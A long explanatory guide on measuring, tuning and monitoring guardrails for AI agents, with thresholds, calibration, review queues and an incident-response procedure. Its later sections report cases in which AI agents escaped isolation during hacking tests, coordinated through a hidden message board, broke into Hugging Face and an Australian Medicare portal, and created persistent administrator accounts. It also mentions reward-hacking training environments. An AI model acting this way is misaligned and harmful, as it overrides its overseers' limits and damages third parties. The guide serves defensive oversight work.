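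*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) argues that if blocking an action changes what an agent proposes next, runs recorded without a guardrail may not show the guardrail's trade-off between misses and false alarms in live use. For example, an agent that retries ten times gives the guardrail ten chances to make a mistake.

Restarting from the blocked step is also the most practical remedy. Zhao and colleagues tested it with an agent working in a command shell. A log of 7,200 runs wasn't enough to decide whether to adopt either of two guardrails that let the agent retry. They then restored saved copies of the agent's environment from the points where each guardrail would have refused an action, and let the agent continue. This led to the same decisions as a live test, with about half as many agent calls. The operations team could do the same with a test copy of the customer database, and count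 how often the agent still finishes the job safely.

The restored environment has to match the original closely. In the same study, predictions went wrong when the researchers started agents in a clean workspace, whereas live agents shared a used one. Predictions also went wrong when the researchers told the agent about the guardrail. An email that the agent has already sent, or a colleague's reply to it, may be impossible to recreate.

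A company can also test the guardrail and the agent together from the start. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's screen, tests the same guardrail on single recorded decisions and on complete tasks. In complete tasks, the guardrail gives the agent a reason for each block, and the agent proposes another action from the same state. If the guardrail approves none of the proposals within a set number of tries, the task counts as a failure. The company can then measure the work lost to blocking as well as the errors in single verdicts.

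Zhao and colleagues advise logging under the most permissive guardrail that is still safe, then replaying the log under stricter ones. A log recorded under a strict guardrail can't be used to test a looser one, because it doesn't show what would have happened after the actions it blocked. The company can therefore use a month of log-only data on the operations agent's settings changes to test many stricter rules. But it blocks flagged deletions from the first day, so for those it will have to rely on the calls that an engineer later releases and on reruns in a test copy.

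### Checking the replay in log-only mode

Running a guardrail in log-only mode on live traffic can reveal faults in the replay. The stored runs may be out of date, or the guardrail may have received information during replay that arrives too late in real use. A live guardrail can also time out when the system is busy.

The simplest check is to compare the number of live flags with the number predicted by replay, about 1,090 a month. Chance alone would usually shift the live count by no more than about 65, or somewhat more if flags cluster in the same runs. If the guardrail raises 1,600 flags in a month, the team should replay that month's stored runs and compare the live and replayed verdicts for each call.

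Different verdicts on the same call point to a fault in the set-up, such as a missing input, or to a language-model guardrail that doesn't always give the same answer. If the verdicts match but the number of flags has risen, the agent's work has changed since the company collected its sample. The company then needs to label new actions before it can rely on the old error rates.

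## Setting and adjusting thresholds from live data

Many guardrails return a score, and the company has to choose the score at which the software blocks a call. Suppose the guardrail gives a call a probability $p$ of being unacceptable. Letting the call run costs $pL$ on average and blocking it costs $(1-p)C$, where $L$ is again the loss from an unacceptable call and $C$ the loss from a wrong block. Blocking is cheaper when

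$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If a harm costs as much as 50 wrong blocks, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so the company should block a call even if it is 97% likely to be fine. This rule applies to each call, unlike the earlier rule for choosing between blocking and logging, which used the guardrail's average error rates. It also gives each type of action its own threshold. If a wrong block costs $15, the threshold is 9% for a harm of $150 and 0.003% for the loss of a $500,000 database. Hardly any score is reliable enough to show that a risk is below 0.003%, which is another reason to block such deletions until a person approves them.

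The comparison with the threshold belongs in ordinary code, not in the guardrail's instructions. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four AI code reviewers how likely proposed code changes were to fail their tests. Some prompts made the penalty for approving a bad change ten times the penalty for rejecting a good one, which gives a threshold of 9.1%. The reviewers' estimates under these prompts differed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average from their estimates under equal penalties, although the evidence was the same. One model gave the exact threshold as its estimate in 37 of 80 cases. All four made decisions that led to higher total penalties than rejecting every change would have. Applying the 9.1% threshold in code to the equal-penalty estimates reduced the total for all four, but the code accepted almost no changes because the estimates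 weren't good enough to pick out the safe ones.

### Calibrating the scores

The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 2 in 100 calls scored at 2% are unacceptable. A guardrail can rank calls well by risk and still be badly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the most accurate guard models it tested, gave less reliable probabilities than their accuracy would suggest. A guardrail developed on test cases that were half harmful may also score calls far too high for an agent that makes one unacceptable call in 2,000.

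To fix this, the company groups its logged calls by score, has people label a random sample from each group, and replaces the raw score with the share they find unacceptable. If reviewers label 400 calls that scored around 0.65 and find 8 unacceptable, the estimated rate for that score is about 2%, and the company should start blocking there. With only 8 unacceptable calls, the 95% interval runs from 1% to 4%, so the company will need to revise the threshold as it collects more labels.

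The most recent calls are poor data for setting thresholds because some harms are discovered late. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes leaving the latest 60 days of payments out of the data for a fraud model at the payments company Stripe, since cardholders can take weeks to notice a fraudulent charge.

A company with no labelled breaches can still set a threshold from acceptable calls. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) did this with 192 legitimate replies from AI agents, setting the threshold just above the fourth-highest score so that at most three replies, or under 2%, would raise an alert. This method controls false alarms but leaves the miss rate unknown. A low false-alarm rate also requires a large sample. For the operations agent, a 2% rate would mean about 4,000 false alarms a month, but 192 calls are too few to set a threshold for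 0.5%, because that is only about one call in the sample.

### Sending uncertain calls to a person

The software can also send calls with mid-range scores to a person. Stripe's fraud product, for example, lets businesses queue medium-risk payments for review.

Suppose a careful ten-minute review costs $10, a wrong block costs $15 and a harm costs $750. If $p$ is the probability that a call is harmful, reviewing the call is cheaper than allowing it when $p$ is above 10/750, or 1.3%. Reviewing is cheaper than blocking when $(1-p) \times 15$ is more than 10, or when $p$ is below 33%. The software should therefore allow calls below 1.3%, block those above 33% and send the rest to a person.

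This assumes that the reviewer is always right. When a reviewer misses an unacceptable call, the company pays for the review and also suffers the harm. With these costs, the middle band is worth having only if reviewers catch at least 68% of unacceptable calls. The paid testers in Anthropic's study fell far short of that. Anthropic reports that they refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers didn't know what the study was measuring, so a trained reviewer should do better, and the company can check this by planting a few known breaches in the review queue.

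People may also pay more attention to decisions that come up less often. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its permission prompts. Users have more reasons to reject a plan than a command, so attention probably explains only part of the gap.

### Fitting the flags to the reviewers' time

In the running example, manually reviewing all 1,090 flags at ten minutes each would take about 180 hours a month, which is more than one full-time job. A careful review includes reading the run and sometimes asking the requester what they meant, though two minutes may be enough to label a clear case. The table compares three ways to reduce the work, using invented figures for their effects.

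| Change | To review each month | Hours | Breaches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,090 flags | 182 | 10 |
| Raise the threshold | 475 flags | 79 | 25 |
| Group repeated flags | 450 groups | 75 | 10, plus any that reviewers dismiss with their group |
| Exempt restarts of test servers | 688 flags | 115 | 12 |

Raising the threshold saves the most work per minute of engineering, but here it costs more than it saves. It removes 615 flags, 15 of them breaches, which saves the company about $6,200 of reviewers' time but causes about $11,300 of extra harm. Exempting test servers removes 402 flags, only two of them breaches, which saves about $4,000 and costs $1,500.

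Grouping flags is useful when an agent retries a blocked command ten times and raises ten flags. The software should group flags only if they share a run, a tool and a target. If it groups all deletions in a run, a reviewer who checks one harmless deletion could dismiss the whole group, including a deletion that selects too many customers.

Narrowing a rule to reduce false alarms can also make it miss real breaches. The documentation for Grafana's guards gives `Bash(*rm*)` as an example of a pattern for blocking shell commands, where `rm` is the command that deletes files. The pattern would also match the harmless `npm run format`, because "format" contains "rm". Changing it to `Bash(rm *)` would remove that false alarm, but the guard would then miss a deletion later in the line, as in `cd /data && rm -r old`. Grafana counts how often each rule triggers, so engineers can start with the rule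 that triggers most often and test a narrower version on stored breaches before switching to it.

### The measured rates of Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's auto mode has the fullest published record of any deployed guardrail of this kind. Outside researchers Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a November version in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, using the same 128 ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues had used in April.

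| Test | Size | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' tool calls | 10,000 calls | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, real overreaching actions | 52 actions | 17% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, synthetic data theft | 1,000 attempts | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, planted commands, August | 1,053 commands | 11% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, Apollo Research's attacks, August | Not stated | 7%, down from 12% | Not measured |
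| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous tasks, April | 253 actions | 81% (95% interval 74% to 87%) | 32% of those the classifier checked |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous tasks, November | 76 actions | 54% | 37% |

The first three rows are for the whole two-stage system. The fast filter alone missed only 1.8% of the synthetic attempts, but its 8.5% false alarm rate would produce about 17,000 false alarms a month for the operations agent, compared with about 800 for the whole system.

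Anthropic's August article gives new miss rates but no new false alarm rate. The earlier figure of 0.4% may be out of date, because Anthropic had since given the classifier more information and new rules. False alarms alone could explain why about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal, which the article presents as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". At 0.4% per call, a session with 26 checked calls has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a Gusto engineer says the refusals he met were justified, which is better evidence, though from one person.

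The results on ambiguous tasks are much worse, and no threshold would fix them. In the November test, the classifier blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of in-scope ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The main problem was missing information. Across the three coding agents that Yang and colleagues tested, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool's output. In one case, the user asked for old files to be deleted but didn't say that only their own files were meant.

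The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, such as the owner and the environment, and had the checkers judge the same actions again. Auto mode's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarms from 42% to 2%. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so these results are a best case. Real users would leave things out. Adding the scope reduced both kinds of error, whereas changing a threshold can only reduce one by increasing the other. The operations team should try asking users for the scope of a deletion before it adjusts any scores.

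### Learning from actions that never ran

When the software blocks an action, nobody learns whether it would have done harm. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains it with small loans. A lender knows whether approved applicants repaid, but not whether rejected ones would have, so it can only calculate a best case and a worst case for a looser policy. Similarly, if the operations team considered releasing 615 of its blocked calls and nobody had reviewed them, anywhere from 0 to 615 could be harmful.

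The gap also makes later versions of the guardrail worse. After a year of blocking payments, Stripe retrained its fraud model using the same method and amount of data, and the new model did much worse. Manapat explains that the model couldn't learn from the blocked payments, which included most of the obvious fraud, because they had no outcomes.

Stripe's solution was to let through a random share of the payments its model would block. In Manapat's example, the model would block 100,000 payments, Stripe releases 5% of them, and 4,000 of those 5,000 are fraudulent. That suggests about 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds have scores too low to block, so the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. A refined version releases more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. It weights each released payment by the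 inverse of its chance of release.

Letting a random sample of blocked calls run is unsafe when those calls could do severe harm. Stripe can set a monthly budget for the fraud it lets through because it knows the size of each payment. If the operations team released 5% of the calls it blocks, four or five unacceptable ones would run each month. That may be tolerable for changes to settings that are easy to restore, but the company should never do it with production deletions, customer data or access rights.

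A person can review a random share of blocked actions without releasing them. This works better for agents than for payments, because a reviewer can often tell from the request and the command that an action was unacceptable, whereas a fraudulent payment may look like any other. The reviewer still has to guess how much harm the action would have done. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) adds that the share must not depend on the guardrail's scores. Otherwise, a kind of action that the guardrail wrongly scores as hopeless might never be reviewed, and nobody would correct the score.

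A test environment can show what an action would have done. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs each command in a sandbox, reports the effects to a model that approves or blocks the command, and undoes the changes if the model blocks it. In one case, a user asked for a database update, and the script also deleted three tables. Auto mode had allowed the command, but the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, and each task cost about two cents. Testing severe actions this way is safe only if the sandbox has no working credentials and no route to real systems. Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity exercises show why this needs to be verified first. A sandbox also can't show how a customer would react to an email.

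Appeals, in which the user asks for a blocked action to go ahead, take little effort to collect and reveal the false alarms that matter most to users, but they are a biased sample. Trębacz and colleagues report that in a typical 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agents, the guardrail reviewed 720 and denied seven. In four of the seven cases the agent found a safer way by itself, so users had no reason to appeal any false alarms among those four. Only the other three reached the user. For severe actions, somebody other than the requester should decide the appeal, because a user who wants the job finished is likely to approve it.

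### When reviewers dismiss correct flags

Most of these methods treat a person's verdict as the truth, but human reviewers can be wrong. Anthropic trains its models on many practice tasks, called training environments, and uses automated monitors to flag those that are broken or let the model earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic reports that human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

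By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and every flag needed a decision from a human reviewer. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for problems, reinstating each flagged environment only after it was fixed. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Anthropic doesn't say how many flags reviewers wrongly dismissed. The error rate for agent actions could also be quite different, because a training environment takes longer to judge than a single command.

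The same mistake would mislead anyone tuning a guardrail. Suppose reviewers wrongly dismiss 20 of the 90 correct flags in the running example. The measured precision falls from 8.3% to 6.4%, and the guardrail seems to raise 1,020 false alarms instead of 1,000. These differences are small, but the 20 breaches are now labeled acceptable in the stored data. If an engineer adjusts the guardrail to stop flagging them, its measured results will improve while it misses more breaches.

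A company can reduce this risk by requiring a written reason for each dismissal and having a second person recheck a random sample of dismissals. Dismissals need more checking than confirmations because reviewers have a motive to clear the queue, and a confirmed flag usually gets a closer look anyway.

### What to measure again after a change

A threshold fits one guardrail, one agent and one set of users, so the company should repeat some of its measurements when any of them changes.

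| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| The guardrail's model or instructions | Both error rates on the stored labelled actions, calibration, and the share of refused or unreadable answers |
| The agent's model | The flag rate, error rates on newly labelled actions, and what the agent does after a block |
| The agent's tools | Whether calls to the new tool reach the guardrail, and the false alarm rate for that tool |
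| The users or their tasks | The share of calls that are unacceptable, precision and calibration |

Switching to a stronger model can make a guardrail worse. Yang and colleagues replaced the model behind auto mode's checks, Claude Sonnet 5, with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. Misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but Opus 5.5 had refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

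Sometimes only the threshold needs to change. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) tested a score computed from a language model's internal activity. The researchers developed the score on cases where the model judged an action, then applied it to cases where the model chose what to do. In one model, the score still ranked unsafe cases above safe ones perfectly, but with the old threshold it did no better than chance. A new threshold, set on 24 labelled examples, raised its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe cases) to 97%.

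New users can make the scores wrong even if the guardrail works as before. If a new team starts using the operations agent and the share of unacceptable calls rises from 0.05% to 0.2%, the same recall and false alarm rate give a precision of 26% instead of 8%. Scores calibrated on the old traffic would then be too low, and the software would allow calls it should block.

Not every change is announced, so the company also needs to watch a few figures continuously. Trębacz and colleagues list the ones OpenAI tracks for its guardrail, including how often actions need review, the approval and rejection rates, the added delay, how often users override a decision, and which commands it flags most. A sudden shift in any of them is a reason to label a fresh sample, though the shift may be noise, especially in a small test. When Yang and colleagues tested auto mode's checker three times on the same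 24 out-of-scope actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. An engineer who had changed the threshold between tests could have mistaken this chance variation for an effect of the change.

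## Breaches that were recorded but not stopped

Log-only guardrails and monitors that review runs afterwards stop nothing unless someone acts on their flags, however well a company sets the thresholds. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had records of their agents breaking into other organisations' systems, but nobody at either company noticed for days or months.

A response can fail in four ways:

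- Nobody reads the log. The software records the breach, but no person or program checks the record in time.
- Someone misjudges an alert. A person looks into it and wrongly decides that the agent can continue.
- Nobody has the authority to stop the agent. The person who understands the alert has to find someone else to act on it.
- The victim hears late. The company knows about the harm, but the organisation that suffered it does not.

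These failures need different remedies. A better monitor won't help an engineer who already knows what the agent is doing but isn't allowed to shut it down.

### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents that did so were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they reached the internet and used an internal software service as a message board. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence, with times in UTC:

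| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent in training using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued, and the leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
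| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after agents had overloaded the software service | Responders found that the service was under an intruder's control, took it offline and closed the known holes; security tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again, at 00:06 | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
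| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies' evidence matched |

The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July. Measured from that moment, the delays are:

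| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Late May observation | First data taken | 46 days |
| 27 June alert | First data taken | 14 days |
| 5 July alert | First data taken | 5 days |
| First data taken | 19 July alert | 8 days |
| 19 July alert | OpenAI begins stopping the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| First data taken | OpenAI links its agents to the breach | 9 days |

The 27 June alert is the clearest case of misjudgement. The tool worked, and the responders correctly identified both the source of the scan and the message board. OpenAI doesn't explain why they let the test continue. The scan may have looked harmless because network scans are normal in a hacking test, but agents that are meant to be isolated shouldn't have a message board. The agents had gained administrator control of the software service only the evening before. If the responders had paused the test and looked further,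 they might have discovered that control eight days sooner.

On 5 July, the responders found the intrusion but treated it as a software fault. They closed the holes they knew about and restarted the tests, and the agents found new ones within a day. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not yet understood the wider implications of the message board, and concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

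The problem between 8 and 19 July was that the log went unread. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. Hugging Face detected the attack itself, and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder.

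It is harder to tell whether anyone lacked the authority to stop the agents. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, which suggests that the old ones were vague. But it hasn't said whether the team that noticed the activity in May wanted to stop it, or whom they told. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's own investigation process was outside its scope, however, so the account of who knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI alone.

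Stopping the agents also took time after the order was given. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and that would have kept working after the runs ended. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family. They later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts

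OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, and it halted the tests that same day after finding runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. The review covered 141,006 runs. By its second day, Anthropic had found the three incidents it later used to test its monitors, the earliest from April. It notified the victims on 27 July, and the two it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

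The evidence had therefore been in Anthropic's files for up to about three months, and a search found it in two days. Anthropic's own monitoring had not prompted that search. For most tests, Anthropic ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the runs had finished.

The three incidents took place in six of the 141,006 runs, so a small sample would probably have missed them. Anthropic doesn't say what share it sampled, but a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs ($1 - 0.99^6$). A 10% sample would have missed all six about 53% of the time.

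Reading every transcript afterwards would have found the incidents, but too late for some victims. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to a public software library was available for about an hour, and 15 systems installed it in that time. A nightly review would have found the upload only after the library's own security software had removed the package. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had time to intervene.

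Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were too many to get through quickly otherwise. The agent missed a batch of runs, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* explains that in that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task, but a flaw in the test set-up prevented it. The model then gained administrator access to another organisation's system and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when it ran out of its allotted computing budget. An agent therefore needs a way to end its own run, and the software needs to tell a person when the agent does this.

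Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in July. These included training runs, tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and logs from agents working under other agents. A simple scan picked out the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that contained web addresses or similar signs of internet access. Claude reviewed only those, because having a strong model read all of the transcripts would have been very expensive.

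The search found no further incidents as severe as the first four. Its weak point is the simple scan, because Claude never reviewed the 98% of transcripts that the scan discarded. If an agent had broken into a system without leaving a recognisable address in its transcript, the search would have missed it. A company can check for this by having a model read a random sample of the discarded transcripts.

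### The Medicare portal breach

OpenAI's agents also broke into an Australian government website, and the longest avoidable delay came after the company knew about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Dates are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of what the company described as billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, at least 29 days after documenting the breach.

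The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw it about 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email and 92 days after the breach.

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. But the delay left the portal exposed to anyone else who found the same weakness. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach unacceptable and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure.

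Services Australia has been slow to report breaches too. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that, according to an audit, the agency notified the privacy regulator of 71% of its own notifiable data breaches 50 or more days after learning of them. The comparison is loose because the agency was reporting to a regulator, not warning a victim, but long delays are not limited to AI companies.

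OpenAI warned Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, while Anthropic took three days to notify its first three victims. The difference may be partly due to how OpenAI classified its cases. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a company statement saying that OpenAI followed its standard security procedure for Hugging Face because the agents' behaviour had affected others' security. OpenAI treated another case, in which agents filled a German wiki with their own messages, as an example of misalignment similar to ones it had already published. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code of practice sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki case doesn't clearly fit either category.

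The Medicare breach was a security breach by any definition, so classification can't be the whole explanation. The classification problem is still a good reason to base the duty to notify on whether an agent used someone else's system without permission, because the system's owner needs to know whether or not the incident counts as a security breach.

### Whether an unanswered log is worse than none

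A log that nobody acts on doesn't protect anyone while the agent is running, but managers may count it as a safeguard and give the agent more access because of it. The log also provides dated evidence of what the company could have known. In the running example, a guardrail left in log-only mode for three months would record about 270 unacceptable calls. If one of them harmed a customer, the company would have to explain why it let through a call it had detected.

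That evidence could have legal consequences. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes security expert Marcus Hutchins, who says the law on AI-enabled hacking is unclear but that hacking is an offence only if done knowingly. If he is right, a company that ignores an alert and lets its agent continue may be in a weaker legal position than one that received no alert. Others can also demand the records. In September, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to OpenAI that its answers about the July incidents were insufficient and that it had failed to release the logs he had requested.

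Anthropic's incidents are strong evidence against keeping fewer logs, which this reasoning would encourage if taken by itself. Without stored transcripts, Anthropic could not have done its review, and the two victims it contacted in July might never have learned that Claude had been in their systems. Because Anthropic told them, they could change stolen passwords and fix the security holes. OpenAI likewise found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs.

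A company that kept no logs would still be responsible for what its agents do. In August, 15 State Attorneys General (2026) complained to OpenAI that its model had gained access to other networks "without reasonable controls or oversight". A company without logs would find that accusation harder to answer.

Reading a log late can help victims repair the damage and can prevent a repeat, but it can't prevent the original breach. If nobody watches the log, an operations team should assume that nothing will stop the agent when deciding which permissions to give it. A company that doesn't have the staff to respond to breaches should keep the log but give the agent fewer permissions.

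### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

After its incidents, Anthropic built a live monitor, a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and escape attempts. According to Anthropic, it blocks the action before the tool call runs and ends the task. The agent therefore stops without waiting for a person to read the alert.

Anthropic uses a similar classifier in the environments where it trains models, modified so that training doesn't reward a model for evading it. It has also extended its reviews of finished runs to most other internal uses of its most capable agents. Some high-risk training environments were still on hold at the end of August because they needed a manual review or an updated classifier.

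OpenAI relies more on people, at least for now. It requires reasoning to be monitored in all training and evaluation runs where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building tools to halt every run of a given type at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

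Under the 30-minute rule, if the 12:03 alert on 19 July had paged someone at once, the deadline would have been 12:33. The agents read 956 stored passwords and keys at 14:43, took full control of a server at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. A pause at 12:33 would have prevented all three, provided that staff had rated the alert as severe.

The rule might not have helped on 27 June. The alert that day was correct, and the responders knew what had caused it but didn't think the activity was serious enough to stop. A rule about false positives doesn't clearly cover a true alert that staff consider harmless, so it would be safer to require a pause unless someone can show that the agent had permission for what it did.

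An agent can also do a lot in half an hour. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors find a problem. If staff take another 30 minutes to decide what to do, the agent could continue for an hour. The Decoder reports that the attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour. Anthropic's approach, a classifier that ends tasks by itself, is better for actions that can do serious harm within minutes, though it will also end some legitimate tasks.

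Both companies also changed how they disclose incidents. Anthropic plans to publish findings about its models' behaviour regularly, under set criteria. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues in September and disclosed six more incidents. OpenAI disclosed another four in October, including two that it rated critical but did not discover or disclose until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

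These disclosures are largely voluntary. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far wouldn't cover such events. The companies' descriptions include no figures on how quickly staff have responded since the changes, so it is too early to say how well the new rules work.

### A response procedure for the operations agent

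The guardrail in the running example raises about 1,090 flags a month, or 36 a day. If the company paged someone for each one, people would soon ignore the pages. It should reserve pages for a few severe events, such as flagged deletions, which an on-call engineer can handle at about 15 a month.

The deadlines below are starting points. They should be shorter if the agent can do serious damage faster, and the law or a contract may require earlier notice.

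| Severity | Examples | What the software does at once | What a person must do | Notice to anyone affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The agent enters another organisation's system, sends customer data to a stranger or tampers with its log | Pauses all the agent's runs and suspends its credentials | Answer within 10 minutes and begin an investigation | Within 24 hours |
| Serious | The agent tries to delete production data without approval, or tries another route after a block | Pauses that run | Decide within 30 minutes; otherwise the software pauses all runs | Within 72 hours, if the action affected anyone |
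| Minor | The agent makes an unwanted change that is easy to reverse | Adds the event to a queue | Review by the end of the next working day | When the change is reversed |

The procedure then has seven steps:

1. Name the person on duty. The company publishes a rota with a deputy for every shift. The person on duty can stop the agent without asking the team that uses it. A mistaken half-hour pause delays about 140 tool calls, so nobody should face criticism for one.
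2. Stop first where the table requires it. The software applies the pause before it sends the page. If neither the person on duty nor the deputy answers, the pause stays in force.
3. Look for earlier signals. Alerts and staff observations about the same agent go into one shared record, and a second one within 60 days raises the severity by one level. At OpenAI, this would have connected the 27 June alert to what the team had seen 32 days before.
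4. Justify any decision to continue. Whoever dismisses an alert writes down what the agent was doing and who had permitted it. "It came from a security test" identifies the source but doesn't show that the activity was allowed. A second person checks the explanation for serious and critical alerts.
5. Find everything that is still running. Responders save the logs, then list the agent's other runs and any accounts, scheduled jobs or servers it created. They end or disable each one.
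6. Start the notification clock. It begins when the company has good reason to think that its agent affected someone else, even if the investigation is unfinished. The first message should say what the agent accessed, when, and which passwords or systems need attention. The clock stops only when a person at the affected organisation confirms receipt, so an email to an unattended inbox doesn't count.
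7. Approve the restart separately. The head of security, who doesn't depend on the agent's output, decides when it can resume. Closing the hole isn't enough if nobody can explain why the agent was looking for one.

The company should rehearse the procedure at least twice a year, including once at night. A tester plants a harmless event that counts as critical, such as a marked email to an outside test address, without telling the person on duty. The team records when the alert arrived, when someone answered and when the agent made its last tool call. If the last call comes 50 minutes after the planted event, the agent could have made about 230 more calls in a real breach, and the company should automate whichever step took longest.

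## Explaining a guardrail's decision and reconstructing an incident

After a block or a breach, people ask why the guardrail decided as it did and why the agent attempted the action. If the company kept a complete record of the decision, it can explain the guardrail's decision exactly, because engineers can rerun the same version of the guardrail on the same input and check the result. The agent's behaviour is harder to explain because its stated reasons may not be the real ones.

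### A blocked email that the user disputes

Suppose a finance manager asks the operations agent to email October's refund list to an outside auditor, and the guardrail blocks the email because the list contains customer data. The manager objects that the agent had opened the auditor's contract a minute earlier, and that the contract entitles the auditor to the list. She adds that September's list went out without trouble.

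The decision record links to the general log entry for the tool call and adds these fields:

| Field | Logged value | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail version | Email check 3.2, with the policy of 1 November | Would today's guardrail decide the same way? |
| Input shown | The manager's message and the proposed email, word for word | Did the guardrail have the information the manager mentions? |
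| Score | 0.04 | Was this a close call? |
| Threshold | 0.02 | Why did the software block at this score? |
| Verdict and stated reason | Blocked, "customer data to an unapproved recipient" | What did the software tell the agent and the manager? |
| What followed | The agent reported the block and stopped | Did the agent try another route? |
| Human override | The data's owner released the email at 11:20, after checking the contract | Who accepted the risk, and on what grounds? |

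The manager is right that the agent had opened the contract, but the guardrail never received the contract's text because, like Anthropic's classifier, it receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software should store the guardrail's exact input when the guardrail runs, because the code that selects this input from the transcript may have changed by the time engineers try to rebuild it.

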